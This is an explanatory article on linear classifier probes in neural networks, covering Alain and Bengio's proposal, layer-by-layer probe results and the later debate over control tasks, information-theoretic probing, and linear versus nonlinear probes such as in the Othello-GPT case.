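# Linear classifier probes: Alain and Bengio's proposal and the debate over what probing shows

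## What Alain and Bengio proposed and found

A linear classifier probe is a small statistical model that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, keeping the network fixed, to test what information can be read from them. Alain and Bengio named the tool in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and proposed it as a general way to look inside networks. The first version, posted in October 2016, covered only toy networks. The results below for large image classifiers come from the 2018 revision.

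### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums, and passes the resulting list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and researchers also call the whole list the layer's representation of that input. A layer with 128 units produces 128 activations, so it represents each input as a point in a 128-dimensional space.

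A linear classifier sorts such points by weighted sums. With two classes, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and picks one class if the total is above zero and the other if it is below. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and which class the classifier picks depends only on how far along that direction a point lies. The boundary between the classes is therefore flat. Linear separability is the degree to which a flat boundary can separate the classes.

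A flat boundary cannot separate some labels. For example, if the right answer is "yes" exactly when one of two activations is high and the other is low, no weighted sum of the two gets all four combinations right. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least one layer of nonlinear units between its input and output, can classify all four correctly because its boundary can bend.

### Less information, easier reading

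Alain and Bengio began with a question about information: does any layer of a network contain more information about the label than the input does? Write Y for the label and A₁, A₂ and so on for the activations of successive layers. The conditional entropy H[Y|Aₖ] measures how much uncertainty about Y remains for someone who knows Aₖ. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, and it follows that

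H[Y|A₁] ≤ H[Y|A₂] ≤ … ≤ H[Y|Aₖ].

Alain and Bengio write that "we are pretty much only destroying information" from one layer to the next. Each layer's activations can be computed from those of the layer before, so the earlier layer supports every prediction that the later one supports, and possibly more. Uncertainty about the label can therefore only stay the same or grow with depth, which is a form of the data-processing inequality.

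Yet networks classify well from their last layer, while a linear classifier on raw pixels often does badly. The paper's example is a photograph of a lion, shown as a picture and as a hex dump, a listing of the file's bytes in hexadecimal digits. The hex dump holds at least as much information as the picture, but a person on the savannah could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. Entropy measures the information that could be extracted with unlimited ability, but the person and the last step of a classifying network can use only what their limited abilities let them extract.

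Alain and Bengio used linear classifiers as probes because the network's own final step is a linear classifier. In their view, the earlier layers serve to turn the data into a form that a linear classifier can handle. They therefore measured how well a linear classifier performs when given only one layer's output, rather than how much information that layer holds. A later layer can have lower probe error even though it holds less information.

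### How to fit a probe

The procedure starts from a network at one moment, during training or after it, with its weights frozen. The researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, records the activations h of layer k, and fits

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b).

Here W is a table with one row of weights per class, b is a list of constants, and softmax turns the resulting class totals into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts only W and b to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe assigns less probability to the correct class. The researcher keeps the network fixed by blocking the gradient, the signal by which training changes weights, from flowing back into it. Every layer gets its own probe, and the researcher compares the probes' errors, starting with a probe on the raw input.

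Alain and Bengio compare the probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once without changing it. The comparison is imperfect because a probe, unlike a calibrated thermometer, must first be trained on labelled examples.

Alain and Bengio use linear probes because fitting W and b is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a bad local minimum. If a properly trained probe fits its training data poorly, the cause is the layer rather than an unlucky run. They say that the concept makes sense only if the probe is the best possible linear classifier, or close to it, and convexity makes that a reasonable assumption. Multi-layer (MLP) probes lack this guarantee. When several people suggested them, Alain and Bengio replied that it was "premature" to start using them, though they left room for special cases. Convexity does not prevent overfitting, where a probe fits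 accidents of its training examples, and in their first experiment they used a separate set of 10,000 images to decide when to stop training.

Training probes on a finished network takes modest computation. With ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through the network, but could read stored activations for about 6,000 images per second from disk. Because a probe needs many passes over the data, it is faster to run the network once and save the activations.

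### What the probes showed

The first real test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. Alain and Bengio placed probes on both sides of every operation. In the trained network, the probes' test error fell at each step except for a minor kink at one point. But even before training, when the weights were random, the layers cut probe error from 8% to 2%, mostly through the first nonlinear function. A low probe error can thus come from layers that have learned nothing, which critics later used as an argument against linear probes.

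Random layers do not always help. In the early version of the paper, Alain and Bengio built an untrained 32-layer network and fed it artificial data that a linear classifier could separate perfectly. Over 100 repetitions, the average error rose from about zero at the input toward 0.5, the error of random guessing, at the deepest layers. This is compatible with the result for the digits, which left room for improvement and passed through only a few random layers. The artificial data was already perfectly separable, so random layers could not improve it, and passing through many of them made it harder to separate.

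For large networks, Alain and Bengio used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ResNet-50, probe error fell from 0.99 at the input, barely better than guessing, to 0.31 at the last block, with one tiny reversal. Some layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, produce more than 400,000 activations per image, and in the early version Alain and Bengio reported that training some 20 probes for every saved copy of the network was "absolutely impossible". In the revision they gave each probe 1,000 activations chosen at random. They acknowledged that this favours small layers, because 1,000 activations are a much larger share of 4,000 than of 426,320, although 13 of the 17 probe positions had more than 100,000. After two weeks of training, probe error on Inception v3 also fell with depth, with almost no reversals.

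The steadiness surprised Alain and Bengio because the training objective requires only the last layer, not the middle ones, to be useful to a linear classifier. They called it "purely an indirect consequence of enforcing this constraint on the last layer" and suspected it deserved a deeper explanation.

Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a problem in a network. They built a deliberately bad network for MNIST, with 128 layers of 128 units each, and ordinary training failed on it. Training succeeded after they added a skip connection, a shortcut that carries the input directly to layer 64. But probes showed that layers 1 to 63 carried no useful signal even after long training, although Alain and Bengio had hoped that the network would first learn to use its second half and later bring in the first. They could not have seen this from the training error, which was falling. This experiment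 is the paper's clearest evidence for the value of probes, because the question was whether those layers passed on anything useful about the digits at all, and a probe for the digits is well suited to testing that.

### From the network's own classes to any property

In all these experiments, the probes predicted the same classes that the network was learning to predict. Alain and Bengio remark that one could also measure how well a layer's activations serve some other objective, but they did not try it. Probing for other objectives later became the main use of the method. Researchers today are more likely to ask whether a language model's activations reveal the grammatical role of a word or the truth of a sentence, neither of which the model received as a training label. A digit probe is expected to succeed on the last layer of a network trained to recognise digits, because the network must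 make the digit available there, whereas a language model is under no such requirement to make the truth of a sentence available.

Others were already asking the broader question about language in 2016. Yossi Adi and colleagues used "auxiliary prediction tasks", in which they trained classifiers to recover a sentence's length, words and word order from the list of numbers a network used to represent it. Sara Veldhoen, Dieuwke Hupkes and Willem Zuidema trained "diagnostic classifiers" on networks that calculated nested sums, to check which intermediate results the activations tracked. Both methods were probes under other names. Alain and Bengio added a systematic comparison across the layers of a deep network and an argument for keeping the classifier linear.

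Earlier work had also compared layers. Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, a journal article that Bengio edited, measured the similarity of inputs at each layer with a Gaussian kernel, a function that declines smoothly with distance. They extracted the d most important components of the resulting space and fitted a linear model to those alone. They considered a layer good if the model reached a low error with few components. They found that representations improve layer by layer and that the structure of the network controls how fast, extending a result that Montavon, Müller and Braun (2010) had reported in *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels*. The improvement with depth was therefore known before linear classifier probes were named, though the kernel method, unlike a linear probe, allows curved boundaries in the space of activations.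 *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to an older method from neuroscience, multi-voxel pattern analysis, which applies linear classifiers to brain scans to decode what the brain represents at a given time.

### Does separability keep rising with depth?

When researchers probed language models for properties other than the training task, the steady rise from layer to layer often disappeared. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks, including classifying texts and grouping similar ones. An intermediate layer beat the last one on nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

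In the language models tested by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), middle layers do have an advantage, but much of the gain comes from probing a different component. Their paper, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, reports results from linear probes on nine transformers, which are stacks of blocks with several components each, across 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Probes usually read the residual stream, the output of a whole block. Moving such a probe from the last block to one 60% of the way up changed accuracy by only −1.1 to +1.3 percentage points. At the same depth, a probe on a normalisation step inside the block did 2.0 to 3.5 points better than one on the last block's output, and the best depth for that component was between 50% and 70%.

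The best depth also varies with the property. A classifier described in *Understanding Large Language Models* judged the truth of unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) likewise places truthfulness in the middle of Google's small Gemma-2-2B, with toxicity and sentiment consolidating later. The best depth for a property can also differ between models. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report earlier studies of other models in which sentiment peaked in the middle layers and then declined, while information about time and place levelled off about halfway up.

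A late decline is not universal either. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort inputs by Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of mental tasks by difficulty, and found that accuracy rose with depth and then stayed high. Some reported declines are also too small to be strong evidence. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) contrasts a late drop with Alain and Bengio's steady rise. The probes predicted whether code that a model was about to write would pass its tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.878 at layer 30 to 0.873 at layer 36. This result covers only the top eight layers of one model.

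A better-supported explanation for the declines is that the last layer of a language model has to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a property that helped in earlier layers may no longer be needed in the same form. In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning on the spot and asked what the person would finally see. In a 28-layer model, probes for the direction the person faced improved over layers 1 to 20 and got worse over layers 21 to 28. Probe accuracy for the size of each turn, which the text states outright, stayed above 99% in most layers. Yang and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the later layers are selecting an answer instead. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reports results consistent with this explanation. On three sets of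 texts, probe accuracy peaked in the early to middle layers, while the activations aligned with the model's output vectors for the correct answer only in the final layers.

Odonnat and colleagues came closest to a direct test, with an image model. They probed it on four datasets, before and after fine-tuning it (training it further) on each one. Before fine-tuning, probes on the middle layers were the most accurate for images that differed strongly from the model's original training images. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose steadily toward the last layers, much as it had in Inception v3 and ResNet-50. Alain and Bengio's own explanation predicts this result. They attributed the rise to the demand placed on the last layer, so accuracy should rise when the probe and the network have the same task, but need not otherwise.

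## Whether a high score reflects the network or the probe

A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the network. If the probe is flexible enough and has enough labelled examples, it can learn any task from any activations that preserve the input. For example, if a layer scrambled each sentence in a reversible way, a large neural network used as the probe could learn to unscramble the sentence and pick out the nouns and verbs. Its accuracy would be high even though the layer had done nothing to make grammar easier to find.

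In 2019 and 2020, some language researchers responded to this problem by favoring probes that are bad at memorizing, others by arguing for the most accurate probe available, and others by proposing to measure how much effort the probe needs.

### Random labels as a control

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue that a probe's accuracy depends on its own ability to learn the task as well as on the network's representations. They consider a probe good if it is selective, meaning that it does well on the real task and badly on a control task that it can solve only by memorizing.

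To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, a researcher assigns a random tag to each distinct word in the corpus. For example, *dog* might be assigned "adverb", and it keeps that tag in every sentence. The researcher then trains the same kind of probe on the same activations to predict these random tags, and tests it on other sentences. Because no rule of grammar connects *dog* with "adverb", the probe has to recognise each word from its activations and remember its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never appeared in training.

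Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of word vectors that ignore context and two layers that use it. The text came from the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus with 45 part-of-speech tags. They also tested dependency edges, where the probe must find the word that a given word grammatically depends on. The control version randomly assigns each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The bilinear probe in the table is the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, and the MLPs have 1,000 units per hidden layer unless stated otherwise.

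| Task and probe (first context layer of ELMo) | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, same MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, MLP with one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
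| Dependency edges, MLP with two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On parts of speech, the large MLP was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe and far better at memorizing, so its advantage may come from the probe. Researchers often restrained such probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training, but dropout did not reliably help. It lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4 for a two-layer MLP on parts of speech, but raised it from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear probe on dependency edges. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better for part-of-speech MLPs and reduced accuracy very little. On dependency edges, the MLPs were more accurate than the bilinear probe, and Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might prefer an MLP there.

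Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2 on ELMo's first context layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer is closer to the word vectors, so a probe can more easily identify the word and guess its usual tag. They also probed an untrained network placed on top of the word vectors. Accuracy was 96.3, close to the second layer's, but selectivity was only 20.6.

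### The argument for the best available probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for restrained probes. They define probing as estimating mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about the property T:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R).

The frequencies of the tags give an estimate of H(T). The other term depends on the true probability of each tag given the activations, which nobody knows. A probe q supplies guesses at those probabilities, and its average penalty on the correct tags is the cross-entropy H_q(T|R). This penalty equals H(T|R) plus a term for the mismatch between the guesses and the truth, and the mismatch cannot be negative. The penalty is therefore at least as large as H(T|R), and subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound:

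I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits for English parts of speech. Their best probe on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, had a penalty of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tag. With a penalty of 0.50 bits, the lower bound would have been only 3.11 bits. A researcher who chooses a simpler probe that estimates the probabilities less accurately gets a looser bound and so learns less about the activations. Pimentel and colleagues therefore see no difference between a probe learning the task and the activations encoding the property.

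They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned weights, which returns the tag a word had in training and the most common tag for any new word. A control task also removes ambiguity, since *love* must always be a noun or always be a verb. Preferring selective probes penalizes memorizing, although people learn much of a language, including its vocabulary, by memorizing.

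Their definition has a consequence that they call "stunning". If BERT never gives two different sentences the same activations, then one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The assumption is mild, because activations can take a continuum of values. Processing cannot add information, as in Alain and Bengio's chain of inequalities, and here it loses none either. Writing S for the sentence,

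I(T;BERT(S)) = I(T;S).

BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about the property as the sentence does. The same is true of any reversible recoding, including the scrambled layer imagined above, so mutual information cannot distinguish a layer that makes grammar easy to find from one that makes it hard to find. Such layers can differ in how easily the information can be extracted. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and urged others to define ease of extraction rigorously, though they did not attempt a definition.

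Their experiments in eleven languages led to the same problem. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context, and chose the best of 50 MLP probes for each estimate. On parts of speech, BERT was ahead in only five languages, by at most 8.8% of the total uncertainty about the tag, and in Turkish it was 4.2% behind. On the labels of dependency edges, such as "subject" or "object", it was ahead in all eleven, by 1.2% in Turkish and up to 12.2% in English. In theory BERT can never be behind, because each word could be identified from BERT's activations and its fastText vector looked up. It fell behind in practice because the probes had to learn from limited data and did not match the true probabilities equally well.

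This supports a reply from Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*. They rearranged the same equation to show that a low penalty can come from informative activations or from a probe that fits the true probabilities closely. The lower bound still holds for a single layer, so an accurate probe does show that the information is present. But when researchers compare two layers, the one with less information can have the lower penalty if its probe fits better. Hewitt and Liang's question about the probe's contribution therefore still matters for ranking layers or models.

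### Counting the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, directly measure the effort a probe needs to predict labels from activations. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations and labels are related in a simple way, a probe can learn the relation quickly, and Alice can save most of the bits.

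In the version that Voita and Titov call online coding, Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe and a training procedure, and divide the data into blocks. Alice sends the first block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels. Both then train the same probe on that block. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the second block, and a label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at a probability of one half, three bits at one eighth. They train a new probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until Bob has all the labels. With S blocks, the total is

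L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁), summed over i from 1 to S − 1.

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and xᵢ₊₁ and yᵢ₊₁ are the activations and labels of the next block. The first block held 0.1% of the data, and each later step roughly doubled the amount sent. A probe that needs most of the data to predict well gives a longer code than one that needs only a few examples, even if their final accuracy is the same.

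Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech data. An MLP with two hidden layers reached 97.5% accuracy on ELMo's first context layer and 97.3% on the second, but the code lengths were 96 and 115 kilobits. When they trained the probes from a different random start, the second layer had the higher accuracy, but the code lengths still differed clearly.

The contrast was sharper on the word vectors below those layers. There the probe was more accurate on the random labels of the control task (96.3) than on the real tags (93.7), but the code for the random labels was longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. In the online code, a word's random tag is unpredictable until the word has appeared, so Alice has to use bits for each new word separately, whereas a regularity of grammar learned from the early blocks helps predict the real tags of later words. Across ten probe designs,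 accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

A second version of the method instead counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, and removes units that take more bits to encode than they save in encoding the tags. Probes for the real tags kept 33 to 75 units in each hidden layer, and probes for the random tags kept 137 to 481. Training determines the probe's size in this method, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitably small probe by hand.

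Description length still depends on choices the researcher makes. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out that the number of bits needed to encode a probe's weights depends on which weights the researcher assumes are likely, and that these assumptions can be chosen to favour a particular probe. They also show that if simplicity is the only goal, the simplest probes do best on one-hot codes, which are lists of zeros with a single one marking which word it is. Taken literally, this would mean that one-hot codes contain more grammatical information than BERT's representations. They propose reporting accuracy across a range of probe complexities and using harder tasks. When probes had to recover whole dependency trees, models that use context did far better than those that do not.

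### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a formal account of the idea that information matters only to someone who can extract it. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher. It contains the enemy's plans in full, because unlimited computation would recover them, but it is useless to a reader who cannot break the cipher. Their definition therefore names the reader. Let V be the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use, and let H_V(Y|X) be the smallest average penalty that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X. The usable information is

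I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X),

where H_V(Y) is the smallest penalty without seeing X. If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers, it is close to what Alain and Bengio measured, with cross-entropy in place of their error rate. Unlike mutual information, it can grow through computation, as when someone deciphers the message or turns the hex dump of the lion back into a picture.

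Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, used this theory to answer Pimentel and colleagues. They conclude from the theorem about BERT "that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". They treat the type of probe as a hypothesis about how the network stores a property, which the researcher has to state in advance. Unlike description length, usable information does not count the examples needed to find the best rule, so they regard the two measures as complementary.

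They also returned to the two context layers of ELMo. They gave one probe only the word vectors and another the word vectors together with a layer's activations. The difference between the two probes' results measures what the layer adds. For fine-grained part-of-speech tags, the first layer added 0.21 bits and the second 0.20. When the second probe received the layer's activations alone, the figures were 0.20 and 0.16. So most of the first layer's lead came from easier access to the word itself, as Hewitt and Liang had suspected. But the second layer did not overtake the first, so the second layer's higher selectivity is poor evidence that it represents parts of speech better.

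The other side also revised its position. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), Pimentel and Cotterell write that the earlier analysis applied only to unlimited data, where using a trained network's activations has no benefit. They propose measuring how much information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of examples. With very few examples, the probes overfitted, and their predictions were worse with BERT's activations than without them. By 2021 both sides were measuring how easily information could be extracted, and they differed mainly over whether to fix the type of probe or the amount of data.

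### How control tasks have held up

Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe can learn a control task, so accuracy on that task reflects the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case where this reasoning fails. They trained a short series of artificial tokens that, when placed before the text, led the language model GPT-2 to output the label itself, without a separate classifier. They compared this method with an MLP probe and a linear probe, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

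| Part-of-speech accuracy | Prompting | MLP probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2, real tags | 94.28 | 94.01 | 89.56 |
| Trained GPT-2, control task | 74.48 | 69.58 | 48.75 |
| Selectivity | 19.80 | 24.43 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2, real tags | 13.14 | 47.89 | 38.84 |
| Random GPT-2, control task | 7.66 | 45.71 | 35.76 |

Prompting is the worst method by selectivity but the best by the test on random weights, where it learned almost nothing beyond the most common tag (always guessing that tag scores 12.58). Li and colleagues explain the conflict with the last row, which shows that accuracy on the control task fell for every method when the network was random. That accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe. The random-weights test also has a weakness, because prompting works through the network's own layers, and random layers may make it hard to learn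 anything.

The same result undercuts a defence of control tasks. Zhu and Rudzicz argued that control tasks are nearly equivalent to Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which removes information from the activations instead of randomizing the labels. Their derivation assumes that the random labels are independent of the activations, but in Hewitt and Liang's design the word determines the label and can be identified from the activations. Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments also provide weak support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the two criteria had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language.

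Selectivity can be negative for a property that a probe reads well. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), selectivity was negative for the length and depth of dependencies at every stage of training in two language models. A word's identity was easier to read linearly than these context-dependent properties. The sign of selectivity was therefore uninformative, but its steady rise during training was still useful evidence.

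Control tasks have also exposed real errors. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, trained MLP probes on six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to predict the answers to simple tasks, such as naming an object's colour. A probe succeeded if the right answer was among its top ten guesses. The success rate for colours was 0.82 to 0.88, but probes trained on randomly shuffled answers reached 0.88 to 0.99, so the high score is not evidence that the activations reveal the colour. Ten guesses cover most common colours, so a probe can score well without using any information about the object. Other results passed the same check. When the task was to give a word's first letter, the probe for one model scored 0.912, against 0.346 with shuffled answers.

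Nadaf tested every probe on inputs absent from its training data, so memorized answers could not have produced the false result. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, argues that control tasks are unnecessary when all the test words are new, as Nadaf's inputs were. New words rule out word-by-word memorization, but a probe can still exploit how often each answer occurs, so the experiment still needs a control or a simple frequency baseline.

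Hewitt and Liang's design suits properties of single words, and Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, notes that how to extend it to whole sentences is less clear. One answer is to design the control around the shortcut a probe is likely to use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted success or failure from activations at successive positions in a model's written reasoning. Success is more common at some positions than at others, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gave each position a random label, and another shuffled the real labels among examples at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so position alone does not explain their scores.

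*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting AI systems, still recommends selectivity as a baseline, but it goes too far in taking a high value to mean that the activations genuinely encode the property. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, showed that a word's activations in BERT and ELMo also contain much information about which words are next to it. A probe might use those neighbours to work out that *love* is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another, even if the network has not represented parts of speech. Such a probe could still be highly selective, because the neighbours do not help it remember a word's random tag.

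## What linear and nonlinear probes show about how information is stored

A probe can pass every control and still mislead researchers about how a network stores a property. They often take a linear probe's success to mean that the network stores the property linearly, as a direction in activation space, and its failure to mean that the network does not represent the property at all.

Both conclusions lean on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent properties as directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, split it into two claims. Linear representation means that the activations h are a sum

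h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of property i in the input and aᵢ is a fixed vector for that property. Linear accessibility means that, for each property, some weighted sum of the activations comes close to zᵢ. A linear probe tests only accessibility. Researchers have often treated the two claims as one, but a network can satisfy either without the other.

### The case for each kind of probe

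A linear probe is unlikely to solve the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network, but a stronger probe can. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026), MLP probes for properties defined by a formula, such as the volatility of a series, scored highest on the first layer because they could recover the raw numbers and apply the formula themselves. Linear probes improved only after a later component had put the information into linear form, so their scores showed where in the network that happened.

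Alain and Bengio used linear probes because the network's own final step is linear. This reason also partly applies to earlier layers. Most layers begin with weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored property in a single step. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear readouts force networks to store information linearly. To test this, they trained a small transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear final step with an MLP. The network reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, and there the linear probe succeeded too.

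The experiment supports the argument when only a linear step reads a layer. But a linear probe in the experiment missed information that the network was using, and ordinary transformers contain MLPs in every block. The argument is therefore strongest for the last layer.

A linear probe can fail even when the network represents every property exactly as a direction in its activations. In superposition, a network stores more properties than it has activations by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A linear probe for one property then also picks up a little of the others. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k of m properties are present at once, reading them all linearly takes a number of activations that grows almost as fast as k², while nonlinear methods need a number of activations proportional to k log(m/k).

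*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million properties, of which 100 are present at a time. Recovering them takes about 920 activations with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one, while a typical transformer layer has 4,096. These figures are calculated with the constant factors in the formulas set to one, so they illustrate the gap rather than mark real thresholds. The proof concerns reading every property from every allowed combination, so a linear probe for one property may still work well on ordinary inputs.

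### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, derive the choice of probe from a symmetry. Suppose two networks give identical output scores for every input. Their activations can still differ. For example, if one network doubles every activation in its last layer and halves the weights that read them, its outputs stay the same. Lee and Kondor prove that, as long as the activations and the readout weights span all the available dimensions, any such difference in the last layer has the form

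h′ = Ah + b,

where A is an invertible matrix and b is a list of constants. This is an affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift the points but cannot bend a straight line.

Lee and Kondor argue that a family of probes should treat two such networks alike. If one probe in the family reads a property from h, another should produce the same scores from h′. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that every probe is a weighted sum of the same finite list of functions. The only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree and the family that contains only zero. Degree 1 gives linear probes, and degree 2 adds squares and pairwise products of activations.

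Linear probes are therefore the simplest useful choice that meets the conditions, but not the only one. The theorem covers only the last layer, and Lee and Kondor accept that middle layers may have other symmetries. The theorem is also not a strong reason to reject MLP probes. An MLP of fixed size meets the first condition because it can absorb an affine map into its first layer, but it fails the second because the sum of two such MLPs is generally a larger MLP.

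Quadratic terms matter when a property depends on whether two things match. Lee and Kondor embedded two values, each +1 or −1, in 64 dimensions and trained probes to tell whether they were equal. A linear probe scored 0.501, about the same as guessing, and a quadratic probe scored 1.000. The quadratic probe can use the product of the two values, which is +1 exactly when they match.

### The Othello board

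The best-known dispute over linear and nonlinear probes depended on a product of this kind. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules, and learned to predict legal next moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

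Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, only somewhat better than on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. This probe barely beat the linear one on the untrained network, so its accuracy on the trained network did not come simply from computing the board from the list of moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

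They also adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one square changed, then checked whether the network's predicted moves matched the legal moves on the new board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Measured against the new board, its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors.

Researchers disagreed about what the probe had found. According to Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted that the probe was computing the board from simpler, linear features. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was nonlinear.

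Nanda noticed one unit that responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd moves, and to the opposite colours on even moves. The network predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so a disc's role depends on whether it belongs to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" and trained new linear probes on the same network.

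| Probe error at the best layer | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network, Li and colleagues | 26.7% | 25.4% | not tested |
| Trained network, Li and colleagues | 20.4% | 1.7% | not tested |
| Trained network, Nanda and colleagues | 25.0% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

With the new labels, a linear probe was more accurate than the nonlinear probe had been with the old ones. A disc is black if it is black's turn and the disc belongs to the player about to move, or if it is white's turn and the disc belongs to the opponent. The direction that represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move therefore indicates black on one turn and white on the next, so a linear probe for black cannot use it. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had separately read whose turn it was and whether the disc belonged to that player, then combined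 the two.

Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's moves by adding the new directions to its activations. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe. So the success of Li and colleagues' intervention was good evidence that the network used the board, but not that it stored the board nonlinearly. A network also doesn't necessarily use a linear representation that it contains. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found a linear representation of the board in a one-layer version of the network, but changing it did not affect the choice of move as expected.

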